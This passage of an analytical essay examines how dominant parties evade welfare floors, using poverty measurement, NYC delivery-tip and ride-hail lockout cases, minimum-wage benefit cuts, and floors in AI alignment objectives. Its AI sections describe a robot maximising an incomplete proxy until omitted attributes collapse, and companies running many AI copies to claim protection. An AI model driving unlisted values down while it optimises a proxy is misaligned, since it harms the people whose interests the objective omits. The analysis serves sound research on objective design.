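In the earlier example, four people have welfare of 8, 6, 1 and 1. If one of the people at 1 dies, the average rises from 4 to 5, and the share of people below the floor of 4 falls from a half to a third. If both die, the average is 7 and nobody is below the floor. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, identified this paradox in all the commonly used measures of poverty. Poor people tend to die younger than rich people all over the world, so the distortion is widespread.

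Their correction keeps the dead in the count. It has three steps:

1. Choose a normal lifespan L, such as 80 years.
2. Count everyone born within the last L years, whether or not they are still alive.
3. Give those who have died a substitute income based on what they earned when alive.

Suppose a village always has one rich resident and one poor resident. The rich person lives for 80 years, while each poor person lives for 40 and another then takes her place. A survey on any given day finds that one of the two residents is poor, a poverty rate of 50%. The corrected count covers everyone who lives there over the 80 years, one rich person and two poor ones, for a rate of 67%.

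The substitute income determines how much an early death affects measured poverty. A person's death leaves her contribution to poverty unchanged if the substitute equals what she earned while alive, and makes measured poverty worse if it is lower. Using Belgian data, Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012) found in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* that giving the dead their former incomes raised old-age poverty rates by about one percentage point. The rates rose by six or seven points when the substitute was an income so low that a person would be indifferent between living on it and dying. Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021) estimate in *Too Young to Die* that ignoring early deaths understated total global deprivation in 2015 by at least 36%.

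The correction therefore gives dominant bargainers new numbers to argue over. Kanbur and Mukherjee themselves warn that changing L from 80 to 70 can reverse a comparison between two populations.

Migration is harder to handle. Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest assigning a migrant an income exactly at the poverty line for the years she spends elsewhere. Her foreign earnings then don't affect the result, but a poor person also stops counting as poor once she leaves. If a floor used this method, the river states could still improve their score by making life so hard that the thirstiest villagers moved away.

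### False claims to protection

Besides removing others from the floor's protection, dominant bargainers can gain by claiming it for themselves. In harm-bounded alignment, a party whose floor binds gets the extra weight η_n, so a powerful party has a reason to exaggerate how much a policy would hurt it.

Suppose an AI system can send the villagers up to ten more litres a day. For each litre, the villagers gain 3 and one of the states loses 0.4. The villagers and the state each have a weight of 0.5, and the floor lets neither lose more than 5. The best policy sends all ten litres, so the villagers gain 30 and the state loses only 4, which means the state's floor doesn't bind.

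Now suppose the state falsely reports that it loses 1 for each litre sent. Its apparent loss from sending ten litres would be 10, so the system can send only five. The villagers' gain drops to 15, and the state's real loss drops to 2. Given the report, the state's floor binds with a multiplier of 1, which raises its total weight from 0.5 to 1.5.

A rule is called strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not prove that harm-bounded alignment is strategyproof, and the example shows that it is not when the floor is a fixed number. They do prove it for a family of rules that settle each question by a vote. The vote counts only the direction of each preference, so exaggerating its strength achieves nothing. The family includes random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person decides. But random dictatorship has no floors, and in the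 worst case it achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible welfare. The worst case arises when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, and such a group is likely to need a floor.

A floor that instead limits each party's loss to a fraction of the most it could gain would keep this particular lie from moving the limit on water. If the state exaggerated all its costs and benefits by the same factor, its permitted loss would grow by that factor too. But the exaggeration would still increase the state's influence on the weighted total.

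### Who is covered in an AI objective

There is no documented case of a bargainer narrowing who is covered by a floor on an AI system's objective, but developers already make choices that could determine coverage. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in ordinary training on human feedback, people's influence depends on who enters the pool of annotators. People who never enter the pool have no influence, and a floor would not protect them either.

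Their own filter, which dropped annotators with too few responses for a reliable estimate, resembles a minimum subgroup size. Dominant bargainers who paid for the data could choose a stricter filter, or recruit in only a few languages, and give equally respectable reasons for either choice.

Others appear in the data only as things people have preferences about. Moral Machine, one of the datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, asks people whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the possible victims include dogs and cats. In the formula, "dog" is a feature that annotators can value, but only annotators have floors. Even an annotator who cares a great deal about dogs does not secure a minimum for them, because the system can meet her floor by giving her more of something else she values. The kidney data has the same structure, with patients as the options and survey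 respondents as the people whose welfare counts.

If animals or future people had floors, somebody would have to estimate their preferences. A farming company that supplied the estimate for chickens could assign a low value to space and a high value to feed. AI systems can answer questions about what they want, but their developers train them and can influence the answers. If AI systems had floors, a company could run thousands of copies that all reported the company's preferences, and claim protection for each one.

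The AI system's policy may also affect who exists. Kanbur and Mukherjee's correction covers people born within the last L years, so it excludes people not yet born. If future people gained floors only at birth, a policy that led to fewer births in poor regions would leave fewer floors to meet. Similarly, if a rule covered only running AI systems, a company could avoid a floor that had become expensive to meet by deleting the system it protected.

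## Moving deprivation to what the metric leaves out

A floor can cover every villager at every hour and still leave them badly off. If the floor counts only litres, the river states can deliver the water to a distant standpipe, and nobody records the hours villagers spend carrying it home. Economists studied this problem in employment contracts long before AI researchers encountered it when designing objectives, and minimum wage laws provide good evidence of it.

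### Why effort follows the measurement

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents preferred fixed pay because they expected teachers to neglect creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

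The model shows when the opponents are right. In one example, a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them. On a fixed salary, she will spend, say, 25 hours on basic skills and 15 on writing if the school asks. If the school offers even a tiny bonus for test scores, every hour on writing costs her money, so she spends all 40 on basic skills. When the neglected task is essential, the best bonus is zero, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

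Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. They think it explains why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common. Commercial construction contracts often reward it, because the buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly. If only the first of two tasks is measurable, and its measurement is free of noise, the best bonus for each unit of effort on it is

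α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task.
- C₁₂ and C₂₂ are second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort. Their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort she drops for each unit of measured effort she adds.

Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth 1 and an hour on writing is worth 3. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces a fifth of an hour of writing, the best bonus is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If it displaces half an hour, the best bonus is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the school should pay less for higher scores. When the two tasks help each other, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger than 1.

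Unlike a bonus, a welfare floor gives no reward for exceeding its threshold. Below the threshold, it works like an enormous bonus, because a deal that misses it is inadmissible. How much the floor harms unmeasured things depends on whether they compete with the measured one. For example, a pipe into the village would increase the measured litres of water and also save the villagers walking. If the states cancel the pipe to pay for a bigger pump at the distant standpipe, the litres increase but the villagers still have to walk.

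### What happens to attributes missing from an objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a similar problem for AI. In their model, a robot changes the world on behalf of a human who cares about L attributes of it but can describe fewer than L to the robot. They make five main assumptions:

- The human's utility rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so that at some point more of one attribute means less of another.
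- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's objective, called the proxy, rises with every attribute it includes and ignores the rest.
- The robot pushes the proxy all the way to its highest attainable value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

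Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the lowest possible value of a missing attribute may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and a missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The robot then eventually drives the human's utility to or below any given level, however low.

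They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 for each, a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 for each and nothing for the other two, a total of 14.1. In the simulation, total utility rises before it falls, so early results would look encouraging.

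The theorems concern an objective that the robot maximises, whereas a floor only has to be met. The dominant bargainers maximise their own gain, which includes neither the villagers' litres of water nor their hours of walking if the bargainers don't care about them. The floor keeps the litres at the threshold but does nothing about the walking. The villagers are still better off than with no floor, when they would have had neither water nor time. A floor shifts harm to an unmeasured attribute only if something else was protecting that attribute beforehand, such as the states' need for the villagers' labour.

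Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to escape their result. If the robot cannot change the missing attributes at all, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, though it is hard to stop a robot from changing things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human can keep revising the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts. Dominant bargainers have a reason to delay these revisions if they can.

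### When higher pay brings no gain

A worker's ability to leave helps protect the parts of her job that a pay floor doesn't measure, such as safety. Suppose a worker receives 12 in pay and 10 in safety, counted in the same units, and would leave if the total fell below 22. Her employer gives her no more than it must to keep her. When a law raises her pay, the employer can cut safety until the total is 22 again.

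| Pay floor | Pay | Safety | Total | Gain from the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 22 | – |
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| 22 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 3 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 8 |

With a floor of 20, her pay rises by 8 but she gains nothing overall. With a floor of 25, her pay rises by 13 but she gains only 3. Each unit of pay above 22 is a real gain, because there is no safety left to cut. This qualifies the earlier finding that stricter floors encourage more gaming. Dominant bargainers can run out of unmeasured things to take away, so a modest floor may be easier to neutralise completely than a high one.

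In this example the floor never makes the worker worse off. Clemens, Kahn and Meer (2018), in *The Minimum Wage, Fringe Benefits, and Worker Welfare*, show that it can if each extra unit of pay or benefits is worth less to her than the one before. Suppose her employer spends 10 on her pay and 10 on her benefits, and her welfare is the sum of their square roots, about 6.3. If the total stays at 20, a pay floor of 16 leaves 4 for benefits and lowers her welfare to 6.0. A floor of 20 leaves nothing for benefits and lowers it to 4.5. Without benefits, she would need pay of 40 to be as well off as before, and her employer would pay that only if her work were worth at least as much.

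### Delivery workers' tips in New York

New York City began enforcing a minimum pay rate for app-based restaurant delivery workers on 4 December 2023. The rate covers what the apps pay workers but not tips. In the same week, Uber Eats and DoorDash stopped letting customers in the city tip while paying for an order. Customers could now tip only after checkout, through a separate process that was easy to miss.

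According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*, the average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 per delivery to $0.93 in one week, and later to $0.76. The average was $2.17 on apps that offered a tip option at checkout. Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Apps Have Caused $550M In Pay Loss for Workers* (2026) names Grubhub as one of them. The department estimates that workers lost $554 million in tips, and that each worker currently loses about $5,800 a year.

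Companies can benefit from lower tips even though they don't pay them. Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026) explains that the apps had raised service fees to help fund the new pay rate, and moved the tip prompt so that the upfront cost would seem lower. Customers will spend only a limited amount on a delivery, and less of it now went to tips.

The higher fees complicate the evidence, because customers who pay more may tip less wherever the prompt appears. They may also tip less because they know that workers have had a raise. But the department found that tips held steady on rival apps, which a general change in customers' attitudes would not explain. The $2.17 figure is a less reliable guide to what workers lost, since customers of different apps may already have tipped differently.

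DoorDash disputes the city's account. John Horton, its head of public policy for North America, told The Independent that tipping after checkout "isn't novel or nefarious" and is normal in many areas of life (*New Yorkers now tip DoorDash just 76 cents per order*). He added that customers had already paid for a large raise, and that workers earned almost $30 an hour before tips while on delivery. Like California's "engaged hour", that figure excludes time spent waiting.

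The defence is partly convincing, since nobody has to tip and diners commonly do so after a meal. But it doesn't explain why the companies moved the prompt only in New York, in the week that enforcement began. SDNY Blog reported that they conceded in court that their economic interests were part of the reason.

The city responded with two laws, enacted in August 2025 according to amNewYork, that require apps to offer a tip option before or during checkout, including an option of at least 10%. DoorDash and Uber sued, arguing that compelling them to ask for tips violated their right to free speech. A federal judge refused to block the laws, which took effect on 26 January 2026. In August he dismissed most of the suit but let the compelled-speech claim go ahead, as Mealey's reported in *Dismissal Mostly Granted In DoorDash, Uber And New York City Tipping Law* (2026).

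The average tip rose from $1.18 in the four weeks before the laws took effect to $2.29 in the four weeks after, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026). The pay floor was in force throughout, so this is further evidence that the position of the prompt matters. The department found no discernible effect on demand, although DoorDash had predicted an immediate drop in orders (Transport Topics, *DoorDash, Uber Can't Stop NYC Law Requiring 10% Tip Prompt*).

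The department also compares the $2.29 with the $3.66 of November 2023 and concludes that tips have not fully recovered. But the $3.66 covers only Uber Eats and DoorDash, while the 2026 figures appear to cover all restaurant delivery apps, so the comparison doesn't show how much lower tips on those two apps remain.

Part of any remaining gap may come from the new design. The laws require apps to offer a 10% tip option but not to preselect it. The department reports that Uber Eats and DoorDash have at times set default tips below 10% in New York while using higher defaults elsewhere. The city took more than two years to revise the rule after the companies moved the prompt, and the revision still lets them preselect a lower tip.

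Even so, the floor helped workers a great deal. Their hourly earnings, including tips, rose from $10.48 before enforcement to $27.32 in 2026. The 2026 figure includes a recent recovery in tips, but average hourly pay without tips had already reached $21.04 by mid-2025, twice what workers earned with tips before enforcement. These are the city's figures for its own policy. They also don't show how many hours of work people can get, which matters because New York's ride-hail companies have responded to a pay formula by locking drivers out of their apps.

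DoorDash later agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle claims that it had underpaid workers in the city or paid them late, according to CBS News' *DoorDash reaches $131.5 million settlement with NYC over delivery worker pay* (2026). An audit of payroll records can reveal underpayment, but not that the tip prompt was moved.

### Health insurance and other benefits

Employers can also respond to a pay floor by cutting benefits. Clemens, Kahn and Meer used US survey data from 2011 to 2016 to compare changes in health insurance across states as some raised their minimum wages. A $1 increase was associated with a fall of one to two percentage points in the share of low-paid workers with employer insurance. The losses occurred mainly among people who kept their jobs.

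| Occupations | Examples | Share of wage gain offset by lost insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Very low-paying | Food service | 9% |
| Low-paying | Retail sales | 16% |
| Modest-paying | Clerks, supervisors of food service workers | 57% |

The lowest-paid workers therefore kept most of their gain. The offset in the modest-paying occupations is large partly because wages there rose so little. Many of these workers already earned more than the new minimum, but employers tend to offer the same benefits to staff at different pay levels. If an employer cuts insurance to pay for raises at the bottom, workers who earn slightly more lose it too. All three figures are probably too low, because the survey recorded whether workers had insurance but not how much employers contributed to it.

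By contrast, an earlier study, Simon and Kaestner's *Do Minimum Wages Affect Non-wage Job Attributes?* (2003), found no discernible effect of minimum wages on the fringe benefits of low-skilled workers. It examined health insurance, pensions, paid holidays, training, shift work and workplace safety from 1979 to 2000.

Both findings may be right. Clemens and colleagues note that their annual samples were roughly 20 times as large as those in one of the surveys Simon and Kaestner used, which makes small effects easier to detect. Their period also included many large minimum wage increases within a few years, while the Affordable Care Act, a major health insurance reform, was already giving employers reason to redesign their benefits. They adjusted for the reform and got similar results, but employers may still cut benefits more readily in such a period than at other times.

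More recent evidence suggests that minimum wage increases reduce employer insurance. *Minimum Wage Hikes Bring Tradeoffs beyond Pay and Jobs* (Clemens, 2024), a chapter in a book critical of price controls, cites two other research teams that found this effect, each using a different survey. Clemens estimates from his own work that lost insurance made the compensation of workers who kept their jobs rise about 15% less than it otherwise would have.

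Clemens also describes studies of farm and shop workers in which the less productive ones worked harder after a minimum wage increase. Their extra output offset a large part of the employers' added wage costs. He counts the extra effort as a loss to the workers, which is reasonable if managers demanded it but less so if better pay made people more willing to work. Few surveys record other possible cuts, such as less predictable schedules or smaller staff discounts, so there is very little research on them and the total offset is hard to measure. A pay floor doesn't measure these cuts either, which is why it fails to prevent the offset.

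### Features missing from an AI preference model

In harm-bounded alignment, person n's true welfare is θ_n · ψ plus whatever the chosen features leave out. The floor constrains only θ_n · ψ, so the system can meet the floor no matter how much harm the features leave out.

Wojtowicz and colleagues took the 15 features for their experiment on language-model answers from a method that Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe in *From Weights to Words*. It has four main steps:

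1. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. Language models group the reasons into a short list of themes, such as conciseness, clarity and emotional resonance.
3. A language model compares options on each theme, which gives every option a score.
4. The method finds the direction in the text's numerical representation that best matches each set of scores.

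For language-model answers, the 15 features capture only about 6% of the variation between answers, while the best 15 directions of any kind would capture about 43%. Answers differ in many ways that matter to nobody, so the 6% doesn't show how much of what people care about the features capture. In experiments with moral dilemmas and films, ten named features captured about 15% of the variation, yet they predicted people's choices at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas did not run that experiment on language-model answers.

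A better test is how well the features predict choices. In the Community Alignment data, they predicted 74.5% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors could come from concerns that the features omit, too little data on each person, or inconsistent answers. In the kidney data, people changed their answers to 6.9% of repeated questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 features are enough.

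They added the square of each feature to check whether their results depend on treating welfare as a simple weighted sum, and most of their conclusions barely changed. But squaring "conciseness" cannot reveal a concern for privacy, so this check does not test for omitted features.

Accurate predictions can also give false reassurance. Suppose the distant wells in the villagers' past choices always gave less water. A model that measures only litres would correctly predict that the villagers avoid distant wells, and would attribute this to a strong desire for water. A floor on litres would then seem to protect them from long walks as well. If the states later dig a distant well that gives plenty of water, the model will wrongly predict that the villagers are very happy with it.

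One remedy is to ask people what they care about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) considers a robot that detects which features its human teacher has left unclear and must decide how to clarify them. The paper assumes a list of candidate features already exists, so the robot's questions can correct the weight on a listed feature but won't reveal a missing one.

Showing people a summary of their inferred preferences is also an unreliable check. In one version of the film experiment, participants could confirm or remove the model's inferences about them. Their corrections did not improve the model's predictions, but participants clearly preferred the summaries that included the corrections. Protected parties could likewise approve a description of their interests that leaves out something important.

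Dominant bargainers who controlled this process could influence what the floor ignores without changing anyone's reported preferences, by choosing the examples, the language model that writes the reasons, or the number of features. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas acknowledge that the features may inherit the language model's biases, and they did not compare the features with an independent list. The bargainers could defend a short list by saying that people can read and correct it. A longer list would leave less out, but the bargainers could instead try to influence the weights in a multidimensional index.

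## Influencing the threshold, the baseline and the formula

Even if a metric covers everyone and omits nothing important, somebody has to decide what value it must reach. Dominant bargainers can lower that value by arguing for a lower threshold, worsening conditions before the baseline is set, or influencing the data that go into a formula.

### What a lower threshold is worth

Suppose a floor requires the river states to supply 50 litres per villager per day, and they would like to supply 40. They could commission a study that concludes 40 litres is enough. If the floor instead forbids any loss compared with the previous year, they could cut the supply to 40 litres in the year before the floor takes effect. Or suppose the floor is half the average daily use in the states' capital, where residents use 100 litres each. If the states count commuters as residents, the average drops to 80 litres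 and the floor to 40.

Each of the three moves lowers the floor by ten litres, so each is worth the same amount per year, roughly ten times the shadow price. In the earlier example, raising the floor from 10 litres to 50 reduced the states' combined gain by 2. Because the combined gain is concave in the floor, the last ten litres account for at least a quarter of that reduction, so removing them is worth at least 0.5 a year.

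A study costs money and may persuade nobody, and steering a formula usually takes effort every year. By contrast, the states may give up nothing by worsening the baseline, since they also save water in the year they cut the supply. The villagers lose water that year and in every year afterwards.

The villagers have as much reason to defend the threshold as the states have to attack it, but they will probably spend less. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each of two states gets a large share of any saving, so each will pay for lawyers. One of a thousand villagers who travels to the capital to testify bears the whole cost of the trip and gets a thousandth of the benefit, so she does better to stay at home and hope that others go.

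New York's dispute over pay for ride-hail drivers fits this pattern fairly well. It was between two companies, Uber and Lyft, and over 89,000 active drivers. If $100 million a year was at stake, each company stood to gain or lose $50 million on average, and each driver about $1,100. In the first of two volumes of the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Public Hearing Comments*, the companies' submissions and attached expert reports fill about 350 pages, while submissions from the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, fill 22.

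The drivers still won much of what they wanted because they had a union with 28,000 members and allies in city government. Animals and people not yet born cannot form a union, so they depend entirely on others to defend their threshold.

### New York's pay formula for ride-hail drivers

In 2018 a study for the commission, which regulates taxis and ride-hailing in the city, found that 85% of app-based drivers earned less than the minimum wage. The city council then ordered a pay floor, which took effect in February 2019. Uber and Lyft pay drivers by the trip, so the floor had to raise the pay for each trip enough to cover the time drivers spend without a passenger.

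The formula does this with the utilization rate, the share of drivers' working time spent carrying passengers. Working time also includes waiting for a request and driving to a pickup. In an example from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation*, drivers are logged in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million, a rate of 50%. A trip with a base price of $20, calculated from its miles and minutes, then pays $20 ÷ 0.5 = $40.

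Dividing by the rate was also meant to stop the companies from hiring too many drivers. If they added drivers without finding more passengers, the rate would fall and every trip would cost them more.

Under the rule in force until 2025, the commission calculated the industry's rate each January from the previous year's data. If the rate was below 53%, the commission applied it to the next year's pay. Otherwise, it applied 58%.

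| Industry rate in one year | Rate applied to the next year's pay | Pay for a trip with a $20 base |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $40.00 |
| 52.9% | 52.9% | $37.81 |
| 53% | 58% | $34.48 |
| 60% | 58% | $34.48 |

The gap between 53% and 58% was supposed to prevent manipulation. David Do, who then chaired the commission, told the city council that this flexibility would keep the companies from restricting drivers' access over minor fluctuations, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes*. It gave them some slack while the rate stayed well above 53%. Near that line, though, it gave them a reason to restrict access over such small changes, because a rise of a tenth of a percentage point cut the cost of every trip by about 9%.

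### The lockouts

In 2024 the industry's rate began to fall below the 53% threshold. In July, Uber's rate was 55.1% and Lyft's was 47.6%, according to amNY's *Rideshare drivers seek federal intervention against 'lockouts' by Uber, Lyft*. Uber had nearly three times Lyft's market share, so their weighted average was roughly 53%.

From May, Uber and then Lyft stopped drivers from logging in for minutes or hours at a time. A locked-out driver waiting in a parked car doesn't count as working, so the utilization rate rises although she is no busier. In the example with two million hours, locking drivers out for 120,000 hours of waiting, or 6% of the recorded hours, would raise the rate from 50% to 53.2%. As a result, a trip with a $20 base would pay $34.48 the next year instead of $40, a 14% cut.

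Drivers also lost income from the trips they missed while they were locked out. California's Proposition 22 defined its pay guarantee to exclude waiting time. New York's formula included waiting time, but the companies could decide how much of it appeared in the data.

Bloomberg News reporters gathered the best evidence on how often this happened. Nearly 900 drivers sent more than 7,300 screenshots to Bloomberg's WhatsApp tipline in three weeks, as one of the reporters recounts in GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*. The companies had said they locked drivers out only when demand was low, but the screenshots showed lockouts at practically every hour of the day, including over 430 near areas where high demand had raised fares. Uber also locked out 81 drivers during periods when it had guaranteed them access. Drivers angry about lockouts are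 more likely to send in screenshots, so the sample can't show how much time a typical driver lost.

The value of the lockouts to the companies is even less certain. *How Uber and Lyft Used a Loophole to Deny NYC Drivers Millions* (Lung, Yin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that without the lockouts the companies would probably have had to pay tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more. The city's comptroller put the possible loss to drivers at over $1 billion a year. Uber and Lyft objected that the Bloomberg model ignored customers who would stop riding if fares rose. This is a sound objection and would lower Bloomberg's estimate, but the companies would still have an incentive to lock drivers out.

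### The companies' defence

Neither company denied the lockouts or said they were good for drivers. Uber argued that the rule left it two choices: restricting access when demand was low or removing drivers from the app altogether. It also complained that the formula used an industry average, so it had to pay more when Lyft's drivers were idle. "The city's rule bizarrely holds Uber responsible for Lyft's failures," a spokesperson said, the Press Herald reported. Uber is right that this is a flaw in the formula. The flaw also works in the other direction, because when one company locks drivers out, they log in to the other company's app and lower its rate.

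In its comments to the commission, Uber denied manipulating anything, arguing that the commission had expected access limits all along. It said that the commission's staff had predicted them in October 2022, and that the 2018 study behind the original formula had alluded to them. But the passage that the commission quotes from the same pages of that study lists other measures, such as limiting the entry of new drivers, lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, and promoting shared rides. It doesn't mention logging drivers off mid-shift.

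Uber also pointed out that the 2018 study expected higher utilization to benefit drivers, who would complete more rides per hour. That is true if utilization rises because drivers wait less, but not if they wait just as long while logged out.

The companies could have raised the rate honestly by stopping adding drivers sooner. Lyft told the commission in June 2024 that it had halted new sign-ups the year before, and Uber says it has kept a waitlist since January 2024. By then they already had more drivers than they could keep busy. Do accused them of having "recklessly onboarded hundreds of new drivers" before locking out tens of thousands.

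### The 2025 repair

The city first negotiated a stopgap. In July 2024 Uber agreed to end its lockouts by early September, and both companies agreed to stop adding drivers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and utilization rates in the for-hire vehicle industry* (2024). The commission adopted permanent rules on 25 June 2025, and amNY reported that they would take effect on 1 August. They changed four things:

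- The commission no longer recalculates the rate automatically. It fixed the rate for time at 53.3% and can change it only through a public rulemaking.
- A separate rate of 68.5% applies to distance, because drivers cover fewer miles than minutes without a passenger.
- A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting her access on a given day.
- Once a driver has logged in, the company must let her stay available for 16 hours, with exceptions for misconduct and similar reasons.

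The first change matters most because it stops a lockout from lowering the next year's pay. Uber's spokesperson said the company didn't expect more lockouts and welcomed the end of a model that had "created perverse incentives", according to TTNews' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*.

The commission calculated both rates from data for May 2023 to April 2024, the latest twelve months without lockouts. Uber objected that this period had not been announced in advance and accused the commission of cherry-picking. Companies can reasonably ask to know the rules a regulator will judge them by, but announcing the period beforehand would have given them another chance to influence the data.

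The drivers' union pointed out at the time that a fixed rate has its own weakness. If the companies hire too many drivers and real utilization falls to 45%, pay per trip stays the same until the commission acts, whereas the old formula would have raised it automatically. Uber, by contrast, worried that drivers might use the 16-hour rule to stay logged in without intending to work, which would lower measured utilization and support a demand for higher pay.

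So far the effect on earnings looks small. In its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026), the commission put drivers' median gross earnings (before expenses) at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week over the previous year. It described this as consistent with levels since 2021, with a modest increase from the new rules. The figures don't show what drivers would have earned if the lockouts had continued.

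New York's restaurant delivery workers face the same kind of dispute. Since their pay floor took effect, the apps have scheduled shifts instead of letting workers log in at any time, according to Streetsblog New York City's *‘Really Precarious’* (2026). The city council weakened a bill against unexplained removals from the apps before passing it, and companies can still lock workers out temporarily without giving a reason.

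### Lobbying or valid correction

The commission proposed raising ride-hail drivers' minimum pay by 6.1%, but settled on 5% after Uber and Lyft objected. The companies had found real mistakes, even though the result looks like a successful campaign to lower a threshold.

Part of the formula repays drivers for the cost of their cars. The commission's economist, James Parrott, assumed that a petrol car used full-time for ride-hailing has almost no resale value after five years. An expert report on the companies' side cited trade-in prices of $9,443 to $13,628, depending on the version, for a five-year-old Toyota Camry in rough condition with 162,500 miles on it. That was 37% to 42% of the original price. The commission asked Parrott to check, and he estimated average trade-in values of $7,200 for petrol cars and $10,800 for electric ones. Including these values reduced the estimated cost per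 mile from $0.871 to $0.850.

The estimate also contained a simpler error. Parrott meant to assume that 70% of drivers own their cars, but his calculation used about 67%. Renting costs more than owning, so this raised the estimate to $0.879. The commission corrected it the day before the public hearing. Applying the formula to the commission's sample trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes with each figure suggests that this correction explains about 0.3 percentage points of the drop from 6.1% to 5%, and resale values about 0.8.

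The commission rejected some of the companies' requests. Their expert wanted the cost of a car spread over seven years, which would have cut the original $0.879 to $0.825. The drivers' union replied that five years is the standard period in US tax rules. The expert also cited consumer websites to argue that maintenance costs far less than the $4,500 a year in Parrott's estimate. The commission kept its survey figures, which it considered better suited to New York's ride-hail cars.

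Each accepted correction was probably right, but a process like this can still push the threshold too low. Suppose a formula contains ten errors worth 1% each, five that raise pay and five that lower it, so that they cancel out. The companies have the money to find four of the errors that raise pay, while the drivers find only one that lowers it. Once the regulator corrects these five, pay is 3% too low, although nobody made a false argument and each correction would pass review on its own.

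The least disputed choices can matter more than the ones people fight over. If the commission had divided the mileage part of the sample trip by 53.3% instead of 68.5%, the driver would have earned about $2.65 more. The dispute over resale values was worth about 23 cents. The separate rate for distance is easy to justify, since a driver waiting in a parked car uses no petrol, but it is a technical decision that few drivers would notice.

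Powerful parties also argue that a floor will hurt the people it protects. Lyft warned that higher rates could reduce demand and force it to remove drivers. The commission answered that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years and had not seen sufficient evidence that they came true. The warning could still be correct for a large enough increase, so a regulator has to test it each time.

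### Halving world poverty, but from when?

The best-known dispute over a baseline concerns the first Millennium Development Goal, a United Nations commitment to halve extreme poverty by 2015. The goal was a target for governments, not a floor, but the choice of baseline works the same way in both.

At the 1996 World Food Summit, governments pledged to halve the number of undernourished people by 2015. In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, they promised to halve the proportion of the world's people who were hungry or extremely poor. UN officials then turned the declaration into a list of goals, in which they changed the poverty target to halving the proportion of people in developing countries who were extremely poor, and counted progress from 1990.

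The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *Millions Killed by Clever Dilution of Our Promise*, calculated what each version would require if it were applied to extreme poverty:

| Version | Baseline year | Extremely poor people in that year | Most allowed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome pledge | 1996 | 1,656 million | 828 million |
| Millennium Declaration | 2000 | 1,665 million | 993 million |
| Millennium Development Goal | 1990 | 1,813 million | 1,324 million |

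All three versions of the target call for halving a measure of poverty, but the last allows 496 million more poor people in 2015 than the first. Population growth explains much of the change. The population of developing countries was expected to be 46% larger in 2015 than in 1990, so the proportion of poor people there would halve if their number fell to 73% of its 1990 level.

The earlier baseline also counted progress that governments had already made. The number of extremely poor people in China fell by 264 million during the 1990s. The world total fell by only about 148 million, so by these figures the number outside China rose by about 116 million. East Asia and the Pacific met the target in 1999, a year before governments adopted it.

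The goals' defenders reply that there was no earlier baseline to weaken. McArthur (2016), in *The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals*, notes that the declaration promised to halve poverty without saying from what year. Officials chose 1990 partly because data for 2000 would not be available for several years. UNU-WIDER, a UN research institute, explains that most of the targets extended the global trends of the 1970s and 1980s over the 25 years from 1990 to 2015, which would make 1990 the natural starting point. Halving a proportion over the 25 years from 1990 requires it to fall by 2.7% a year, while halving it over the 15 years from 2000 requires 4.5%.

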